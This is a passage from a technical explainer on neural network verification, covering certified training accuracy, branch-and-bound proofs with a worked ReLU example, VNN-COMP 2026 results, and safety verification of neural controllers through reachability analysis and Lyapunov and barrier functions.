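
Memory then becomes the limit, because standard implementations keep both the weights and the back-substitution coefficients on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights take up about 4 GB, but bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs with CROWN needed 26.8 GB at its peak, more than the 24 GB on the contest's largest GPU.

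They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread the work across GPUs. *Tensor parallelism* gives each GPU a share of every layer's calculation. With two GPUs, peak memory use for the wide network fell to 13.5 GB on each, almost exactly half. In deeper networks, however, the GPUs would have to exchange data repeatedly to compute precise ranges for the hidden neurons. The implementation avoids this by using intervals for some of these neurons, which makes the bounds less precise. On three digit classifiers from the 2022 contest, the bounds matched the single-GPU result for the shallowest network but differed by up to 5.6 for the middle one and up to 792 for the deepest. All of these bounds are sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to prove anything useful about class scores.

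With *fully sharded data parallelism*, each GPU stores a share of the weights, and the GPUs assemble a layer's full weights only while using them. The calculations don't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, this reduced peak memory by 34–39%.

These savings disappeared when the verifier also tuned its slopes and split the problem into cases, because it then had to store a separate slope for each neuron in each case it was working on. For one digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, so dividing the weights between GPUs saved no memory overall, and communication added 4 MB. Larger networks would not necessarily change this. The largest contest network on Manino's list has 138 million parameters, which take up only about 0.55 GB at four bytes each. Multi-GPU bounding has therefore helped with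 single passes over very wide networks but not yet with the harder problems that need case splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only two GPUs and measured memory but not speed. They propose dividing the slopes between GPUs as the next step.

### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, much as the seL4 team could change the kernel to make the proof easier. *Certified training* does this by including the bounds in the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, so that training favours weights for which the bounds are tight.

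Gowal and colleagues did this with intervals. For a training image x with label c, their method propagates the whole box of altered images and builds a list of worst-case scores ẑ. This list contains the lower bound for class c and the upper bound for every other class. The loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell\big(f(x), c\big) + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat z, c\big)$$

where ℓ is small when class c has clearly the highest score. The weight κ starts at 1, so the network first learns to classify ordinary images, and then falls gradually to 1/2. The size of the box also starts at zero and grows to its full value. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual increase necessary.

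Training with tighter bounds such as CROWN's has so far produced worse networks than training with looser interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two findings that help explain this. Tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to reduce, and interval training produces networks for which interval bounds are comparatively precise.

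The worked example suggests how a network can adapt to interval training. Intervals fail there because x₂ has a positive weight in one neuron and a negative weight in the other. In a network with no negative weights, an input's effects cannot cancel and the output never falls when an input rises, so intervals give the exact output range. But such a network cannot represent a function that falls as an input rises, which rules out most useful classifiers. Interval training pushes the weights in a similar direction, though not to this extreme, and leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

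*Adversarial training* restricts the network less. It runs an attack on each training image and trains on the worst altered image it finds. This underestimates the true worst case, whereas intervals overestimate it. The resulting networks are more accurate and resist attacks well, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images for each of their adversarially trained networks, and it proved robustness for none of the images within 1,000 seconds each. They report the share of provable images as approximately zero, but with only ten images per network, the true share could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Even 26% would be far below what certified training achieves on the easier benchmarks.

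Most recent methods combine training on attacks with training on interval bounds. MTL-IBP minimizes an adjustable weighted sum of the attack loss and the interval loss. SABR propagates intervals through a small box around the attacked image instead of the full box of allowed inputs. Unlike the pure interval loss, neither method's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken the final proof, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

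### What certified training costs in accuracy

*Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a verifier also proves that no change of up to ε can make the network mislabel the image. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps of brightness.

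Most of the current figures come from two 2026 studies. Melis and colleagues introduced a method called AD-CERT and compared it with published results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained existing methods after an automated search for better settings. Both used a seven-layer ReLU network. Each cell below gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent:

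| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.67 / about 0 | 73.55 / about 0 | Melis and colleagues |
| IBP, re-tuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos |
| SABR, re-tuned | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos |
| MTL-IBP, re-tuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | Melis and colleagues |
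| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | Melis and colleagues |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | Melis and colleagues |

AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 9.5 points lower than that of adversarial training at the smaller perturbation and 19.9 points lower at the larger one. At 8/255, it mislabels almost half of the unaltered photographs, which would be unacceptable in most applications.

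Most of this shortfall comes from the trained network itself, so a better verifier would recover little of it. At 8/255, the verifier certifies 35.84% of the images, and a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack left 36.69% correctly classified. The second figure is an upper limit, because no verifier can certify an image for which an attack has succeeded. At 2/255 the gap is slightly larger, with 65.08% certified and a limit of 68.39%.

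One way to recover accuracy is to learn from a more accurate network. AD-CERT trains a *teacher* with adversarial training, then trains a *student* to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. A separate interval term keeps the student's bounds tight. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, whereas the teacher's probabilities provide a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, the student's scores should differ by log 4, or about 1.4. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

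CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but its student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. When Melis and colleagues trained networks with both methods in the same setup, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 points higher, but the settings had been chosen for AD-CERT. Compared with the published figure for CC-DIST, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only about half a point higher, and CC-DIST has the better standard accuracy.

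Training settings may matter as much as the choice of method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose which settings to vary and over what ranges, then ran an automatic search of 300 trials for each method and benchmark. The settings included the learning rate, the training schedule and the weight of the interval loss. At 2/255, SABR's standard accuracy rose from 79.24% in its original publication to 81.96%, and its certified accuracy rose from 62.84% to 64.11%. CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines the two kinds of bounds, gained more than five percentage points on both measures. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, re-tuned MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 30.67% at 1/255, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT.

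The small differences in the table are not enough to rank the methods. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a percentage point. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also chose their settings using the test images, which they say is common in the field. When they chose the settings for CIFAR-10 again using images held out from the training set, every method did worse, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic.

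There has been little progress at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% in 2018. With careful tuning, the same basic method now reaches 35.35%, half a point below the best ReLU network in the table. SortNet does better, at 40.39%, because its architecture guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input does. But it falls well behind at 2/255, so it is not a general solution.

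Verifying the trained networks also takes a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos needed 1,311 hours to verify the MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 and 1,585 hours for the SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours and did not change how the methods compared. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify rather than raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

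## Splitting the problem until every case is settled

The network in the worked example computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1. The property y ≤ 2.5 is still unproven because the best upper bound so far is 3. The verifier now splits the problem into two cases, one with the first neuron on and one with it off.

### Finishing the worked example

Suppose first that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The first neuron is then off, which leaves y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This is at most 2, so the property holds in this case.

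If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x₁ + x₂. The second neuron still needs its upper line, which gives

$$y \;\le\; (x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \;=\; 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 3$$

The bound is no better than before, so the verifier splits this case again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron is off and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, both neurons are on and y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2. Every allowed input belongs to at least one of the three cases, so the proof is complete.

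The same search refutes false properties. If the property were y ≤ 1.9, the bound of 2 in the last case would be too high to prove it. The bound reaches 2 at x₁ = 1, so the verifier runs the network on an input such as (1, 1). The output is 2, so (1, 1) is a counterexample. About one in 39 random inputs violates this property, and many verifiers look for such inputs before they compute any bounds.

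This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and repeatedly takes one from it. If the bound proves the property for that case, the verifier discards the case. If it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the case in two and returns both halves to the list. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ cases in which every neuron is fixed. Linear arithmetic can settle each of these exactly, so the search must end.

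A verifier can also split the range of an input. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and then at 0.5 and recomputing the upper lines gives bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 on the three pieces, which again proves y ≤ 2.5. This works well when there are few inputs, but it can fail when a property holds with no margin, as y ≤ 2 does here. Splitting on neurons proves that property, but splitting on inputs never does, because the second neuron stays unstable in any box around the corner (1, 1), however small, and its upper line keeps the bound slightly above 2.

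### Algorithms for the search

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for the aircraft networks, is based on SMT solving. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Each ReLU gets one variable z for its input and another variable h for its output, and at first the algorithm ignores the constraint h = ReLU(z). Simplex finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. If a pair violates h = ReLU(z), Reluplex changes one of the two values to fit the other and uses simplex to repair the rest. It splits a neuron into cases only after repairing the same pair many times.

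In the example, Reluplex would search for an input with y > 2.5. It might start with both inputs at 0, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.6. This makes y high enough, but h₁ should be 0 because z₁ is 0. Raising z₁ to 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, and then z₂ is 0, which conflicts with h₂ = 0.6. No sequence of repairs can succeed, so the algorithm eventually splits and finds that every case is infeasible. Because Reluplex delays splitting, it may never need to split neurons that have no influence on the property. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also tightens the neurons' ranges using the network's layers, accepts other piecewise-linear functions and can work on several cases in parallel.

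*Mixed-integer programming* hands the search to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi. The encoding adds a variable a for each unstable neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with input z between l and u, the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

With a = 1 these constraints force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. The optimiser first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear. This relaxation gives the same upper line as before, so in the example the optimiser also starts from a bound of 3. It then branches by fixing a to 0 or 1. According to its description in the 2025 contest report by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks and takes the ranges [l, u] from α-CROWN.

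NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, treats the state of each neuron as a true-or-false variable and uses *conflict learning*, a technique from SAT solvers. Suppose the example network had a third unstable neuron with no effect on y. A verifier that split on this neuron first would have to rule out the case "first neuron off" twice, once in each half. NeuralSAT instead identifies which decisions caused the first contradiction. If the third neuron played no part, NeuralSAT records that any violation needs the first neuron to be on, which rules out the same case in the other half. The order of splits also matters, because splitting on an irrelevant neuron doubles the work and improves nothing. Some verifiers therefore compute trial bounds for several candidates before choosing one.

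β-CROWN builds the split constraints into the bounds themselves. The need for this appears if the property is a lower limit, such as y ≥ −0.5. When both neurons are on, y = 2x₁, and the smallest value of 2x₁ over the whole input box is −2. That bound is much too low, even though nothing remains to relax. The calculation has fixed both neurons but ignored what this implies about the inputs, namely that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. β-CROWN subtracts multiples of these quantities:

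$$y \;\ge\; 2x_1 - \beta_1(x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0$$

The subtracted terms are never negative in this case, so the right-hand side is a valid lower bound for any nonnegative β₁ and β₂. When both are 1, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. A verifier would not need to split for this property, since lower lines with slope 0 already prove it. The earlier α-CROWN verifier left such constraints out of its bounds and solved a linear program when a fully split case remained unsettled. β-CROWN tunes the β values and the slopes α together by gradient steps, so a GPU can bound many cases at once.

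Later additions to α,β-CROWN reduce the number of cases further. It can add *cutting planes*, constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. A 2025 addition lets it discard parts of an input region that cannot contain a violation. Its developers reported that this cut the running time by more than half in verifying stability conditions for neural controllers.

### Why verification is NP-complete

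Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check by running the network, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other whose positive answers are easy to check.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the 3-SAT problem, each clause joins three conditions by *or*, such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) then outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such neuron per clause can output

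$$y_1 = 1 - (\text{number of failed clauses})$$

which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to rule these out. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If y₂ is the sum of these expressions over all variables, then an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and no known algorithm is.

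Manino used an encoding of this kind to build a contest benchmark called SAT ReLU. It contains 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't, each with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 puzzles under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per puzzle.

NP-completeness implies that, unless P = NP, every verifier will be slow on some networks. If the number of cases doubles with each neuron, doubling the computing power lets a verifier handle only one more neuron in the same time. But this is the worst case, and a particular trained network may not be one of the hard ones. Bounds often settle many cases at once, as in the example, which needed three cases instead of four. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, whereas a proof may have to cover a very large number of cases.

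### What the annual contest measures

The best public evidence on how often these methods finish comes from VNN-COMP, an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An *instance* is one network with one property and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related instances. Teams choose among cloud computers of equal cost, and the organisers run every tool themselves.

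A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points. A timeout, an error or the answer "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in one 2026 benchmark but scored zero there because of 86 penalties. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a working counterexample. Each benchmark's scores are then rescaled to give its best tool 100 points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

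α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT and PyRAT came second and third in 2025. The leading tools on the main track in 2026 were:

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proved | Refuted | Solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |

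Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. The contest recorded no wrong answers from it on the main track. A coding agent can thus do much of the programming that a competitive verifier requires. But Bak had already written nnenum, another verifier in the contest, and helps to organise the event, so it is less clear that someone without a background in verification could have directed the work.

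SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that never splits, hints at how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. It ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that simple methods find most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks, while most of the proofs need splitting.

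Benchmarks often leave out easy instances, so the solved percentages do not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new problem. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 classes, excludes every image that basic CROWN bounds could verify, so SuperSimple proved none of its instances. The percentages are more useful for tracking progress. α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 80% in 2026, a larger change than a different random choice of images would normally produce. On TinyImageNet it barely improved, from 87.5% to 88.5%.

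### Why parameter counts mislead

The contest's networks range from a few hundred parameters to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on seven benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's smallest network. "Unsolved" combines timeouts, errors and "unknown" answers because the published totals do not separate them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
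|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

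α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network but left a fifth of the CIFAR-100 instances unsolved, although those networks are at least 36 times smaller. What matters most for the search is the number of neurons that are unstable on the given inputs. Some of the VGG-16 properties change only a single pixel. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 for the original picture, every input has a weight of 0.5, and a changed value can move by 0.1. If one value changes, the neuron's input stays between 2.95 and 3.05, so the neuron is always on and needs no split. If 3,072 values change, the range is −150.6 to 156.6 and the neuron is unstable. The network has the same number of parameters in both situations.

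Having few inputs also limits the number of cases. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between on and off at a straight line in the plane, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 300 neurons, that is at most 45,151 regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. This helps explain how verifiers can handle lattice networks with 67 million parameters. It also helps that many of those parameters are zero.

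Small networks can also be hard to verify. The drone benchmark has only 275 parameters, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to prove any of its properties. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. This doesn't change whether the property is true, but it makes the property harder to prove.

The clearest evidence of current limits comes from networks trained to be verifiable. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers for a new benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out. The benchmark has 60 instances, chosen to include many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them in the contest.

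These timeouts can make it unclear which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of images for the standard network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The true share of robust images could therefore be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network might be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

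### Dividing the network and reusing earlier work

Branch and bound divides the set of inputs or neuron states and keeps the whole network in every case. *Compositional verification* divides the network. CoVeNN, a framework by Hai Duong, David Shriver, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, cuts a network into consecutive parts and verifies them one at a time with an existing verifier. For two parts f₁ and f₂, the verifier needs an intermediate set S such that

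$$x \in X \Rightarrow f_1(x) \in S \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \in S \Rightarrow f_2(h) \in Y$$

Together, these steps prove the property for the full network. Each step needs less memory because it involves fewer layers, and verifiers often run out of memory on large networks.

The difficulty is choosing S. If we cut the example network after its two neurons, the simplest choice of S is the pair of ranges from interval propagation, which gives only y ≤ 4. Adding the constraint that the neurons' outputs sum to at most 2 would be enough, but proving that constraint is the original problem. A useful S has to keep the relations between neurons that the proof needs, without being as hard to establish as the original property. CoVeNN searches for such a set automatically, refining its assumptions when they are too loose.

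Verifiers can also save work across a series of similar questions. For example, finding the largest ε for which an image classifier is robust may require verifying the same network at many values of ε. Most verifiers start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proposes recording the combinations of neuron states that earlier runs ruled out. The method can be added to any verifier that uses branch and bound.

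Reusing an earlier conclusion is safe only if it still holds. In the example, the search for y > 2.5 ruled out every input for which the first neuron is off. This remains true for a smaller input box or a higher limit such as 2.7. It fails for a limit of 1.9, because the input (1, −1) leaves the first neuron off and gives y = 2. In the search for the largest ε, conflicts found at one value therefore carry over to smaller values but not to larger ones.

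### Choosing settings and diagnosing timeouts

Once the property and the network are in the right format, the search runs automatically, but someone still has to configure it. The user has to decide whether to split inputs or neurons, how many cases to run on the GPU at once, how long to look for counterexamples first, and whether to call a mixed-integer solver. NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark, depending on the size of the network and its inputs. Configuration may take more work than the contest suggests, because the teams know their own tools and most of the benchmarks.

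Some tools need less tuning than others. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs on all kinds of contest benchmarks without tuning. In 2025 it solved 2,437 instances on the main track, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575, so a user without expert settings could have come within about 5% of the winner. In 2026, with more benchmarks, the gap was 17%. The results do not show how much of either gap comes from tuning, because the tools also use different algorithms. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to involve less tuning.

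When a verifier times out, the property may be true but require too many cases, or it may be false with a counterexample that is hard to find. A timeout should therefore not be taken as weak evidence that the property holds. SoundnessBench, a 2026 benchmark, includes counterexamples designed to escape standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while PyRAT found 7. The property was false for most of the 39 instances that PyRAT left unsolved.

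The user can start by checking the gap between the best proved bound and the worst output found so far. At the beginning of the worked example, the proved bound is 3 and a quick search finds outputs of 2, so the network might or might not stay within a limit of 2.5. If further splitting steadily lowers the bound, more time may be enough. If the bound hardly moves, the user can try splitting on inputs instead of neurons, or ask for tighter bounds in the hidden layers. Sometimes the only practical choice is to prove the property for a smaller set of inputs or to retrain the network. Both change what the proof is about, so someone who knows what the application needs should decide.

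## Verifying a network that controls a physical system

The properties so far concern a single call to a network. A controller runs in a loop: it reads the state of a machine and chooses an action, and the action changes the state it reads next. If the loop runs in steps of fixed length, then

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = N(x_t)$$

Here x is the state, such as a position and a speed, u is the action, N is the network and f describes the physics. A safety property now has to hold for every x in the sequence, which may be thousands of steps long or infinite.

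### How safe-looking steps add up to a failure

A small example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, take it from an older verification problem and put a neural network at the wheel. The state consists of the wind speed w, the car's distance p from the centre of the road, its sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. One step changes them as follows:

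$$w' = w + \delta, \qquad p' = p + v + w', \qquad s' = p' + \varepsilon', \qquad v' = v + c(s', s)$$

The wind shifts by δ, at most 1 in either direction, and the sensor is off by ε′, at most 0.25. The controller c takes the last two readings as input and adjusts the velocity. The car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, and it must stay within 3 units of the centre.

The controller c(s′, s) = −s′ always steers towards the centre, and it steers harder the further out the car is. If a network behaved this way, a network verifier could prove it for every reading. But with a perfect sensor, the car's next position is p″ = p′ − p + δ, where δ is the latest shift in the wind. The car swings from side to side, and gusts at the wrong moments make the swings wider. Wind shifts of 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 take it to positions 0, −1, −2, −1, 2 and 4, the last of which is off the road. If these six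 shifts keep repeating, the car is 20 units out after 30 steps and 200 units out after 300.

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) distinguishes *static* properties, which concern a single call to the network, from properties of the feedback loop. Methods for verifying static properties generally do not work for loops, because an action can have delayed consequences. In some cases, though, a static property is strong enough to imply the desired property of the loop. The main approaches differ in how long their guarantee lasts and in who has to find the static property.

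### Enclosing every state the loop can reach

*Reachability analysis* follows a whole set of states instead of a single one. It starts with the set of allowed initial states and computes an enclosure of every action the network could output there, using bounds like those for single calls. It then computes an enclosure of every state the physical system could reach from those states under those actions. The next step starts from that enclosure. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed.

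The physics usually involves differential equations, so the tools must enclose the system's curved trajectories between two network calls. A common choice is a *Taylor model*, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

Every enclosure is slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. The crosswind car shows how quickly the excess can grow. With a better controller, c(s′, s) = s − 2s′, and a perfect sensor, the car's next position is δ, so it is never more than 1 unit from the centre. A tool that keeps a separate interval for each quantity computes limits on this distance of 1, 5, 21, 85 and 341 after one to five steps. The velocity largely cancels the wind, but separate intervals do not record this, so the wrapping effect occurs again, over time steps instead of layers.

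Tools reduce the problem by using sets that keep the relations between quantities. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses *polynomial zonotopes*, a curved version of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the physics. Tools can also split the set of initial states into smaller boxes, as in branch and bound on inputs, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables.

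### What the tools solved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares these tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach performed on 12 benchmarks. In ten of them, at least one tool settled every question, by proving the property or finding a violation, although one of the ten required a simplification. The table shows selected results from three of the tools. "Calls" is the number of times the network acts before the time limit in the property.

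| Benchmark | Calls | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 20 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 50 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 30 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 30 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
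| Spacecraft docking | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | smaller set only | unknown | no result |

The two unsolved benchmarks show different limits. In the last one, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which requires 500 calls to the network. No other benchmark requires more than 50. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set of initial states.

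Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying spacecraft docking to the property, which is nonlinear because it limits the craft's speed according to its distance from the target. The property cannot be the only cause, because CORA's enclosure of the reachable states also "explodes over time" while simulated runs look stable. JuliaReach proved the property with the ranges of the two initial velocities halved.

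VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. Its benchmark tests whether following the advice keeps two aircraft apart, a question that the rules for single advisories left open. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it, and the vertical gap has to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. An advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration, and the property should hold for every choice. The published results simplify this to two cases, a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

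The tools proved the property for both pilots at an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second and found violations for both at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the middle pilot is safe but the other is not, so a proof for a typical pilot does not rule out violations by other pilots. The proofs at 19.5 also do not cover a pilot who mixes the two pilots' habits.

The choice of physical model can also change the verification result. In the benchmarks, a network updates its action at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between. immrax cannot model this, so it treats the network as reacting continuously. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property, while immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems, so someone has to know which system matches the real hardware.

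Progress since the year before was mostly in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on the same benchmarks, and the four returning tools settled essentially the same questions as the year before. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Better training can produce a larger speedup. Of two navigation networks with the same size and task, CORA verified the one trained on sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single states.

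The tools still need users who know them well. The CORA team tuned parameters for every benchmark, and the JuliaReach team chose separate settings and splits for each. Teams also copy the equations from plain files, because the physics and the property have no shared file format like VNN-LIB.

A proof that a system is safe for 5 seconds does not show that it is safe in the sixth, unless all the states at some later step lie inside the initial set again. In that case the same proof applies again from that step, so the system is safe forever. Fink and colleagues note that a few methods use inductive arguments of this kind, but most stop at a fixed number of steps.

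### Proving safety for all time with a learned function

An alternative is to look for an invariant, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. For a controller, it is convenient to express the invariant as a function that assigns a number to every state.

A *Lyapunov function* V works like a measure of energy that always drains away. If the target state is 0 and π is the controller, the conditions are

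$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) - V(x) < 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne 0$$

The last condition refers to a single step, so a verifier can check it without following the system through time. If it holds everywhere, V keeps falling and the system settles at the target. In the one-variable system x′ = (x + x³)/2 with V(x) = x², V falls whenever x is strictly between −1 and 1 and not 0. Starting from 0.8, the state moves to 0.66 and then 0.47. Starting from 1.2, it moves to 1.46 and then 2.30, and it never comes back. The states from which a system settles at the target form its *region of attraction*, and the practical aim is to prove that this region is large.

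Checking the conditions only on a limited region X is not enough, because a step could lower V and still land outside X, where the conditions have not been checked. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) solve this by finding c*, the smallest value of V among the states outside X that can be reached from X in one step. They then keep only the states in X where V is below some c < c*. A step from one of these states lowers V further, so it cannot reach a state outside X, where V would be at least c*. The next state is therefore also in X with V below c, and the same argument applies to each later step.

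A *barrier function* B proves that a system avoids danger, whether or not it settles anywhere. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider systems that move continuously according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Let C be the set of states where B(x) ≥ 0. All of C has to be safe, and for every x in C some allowed action u must satisfy

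$$\nabla B(x)\,\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) + \alpha\big(B(x)\big) \ge 0$$

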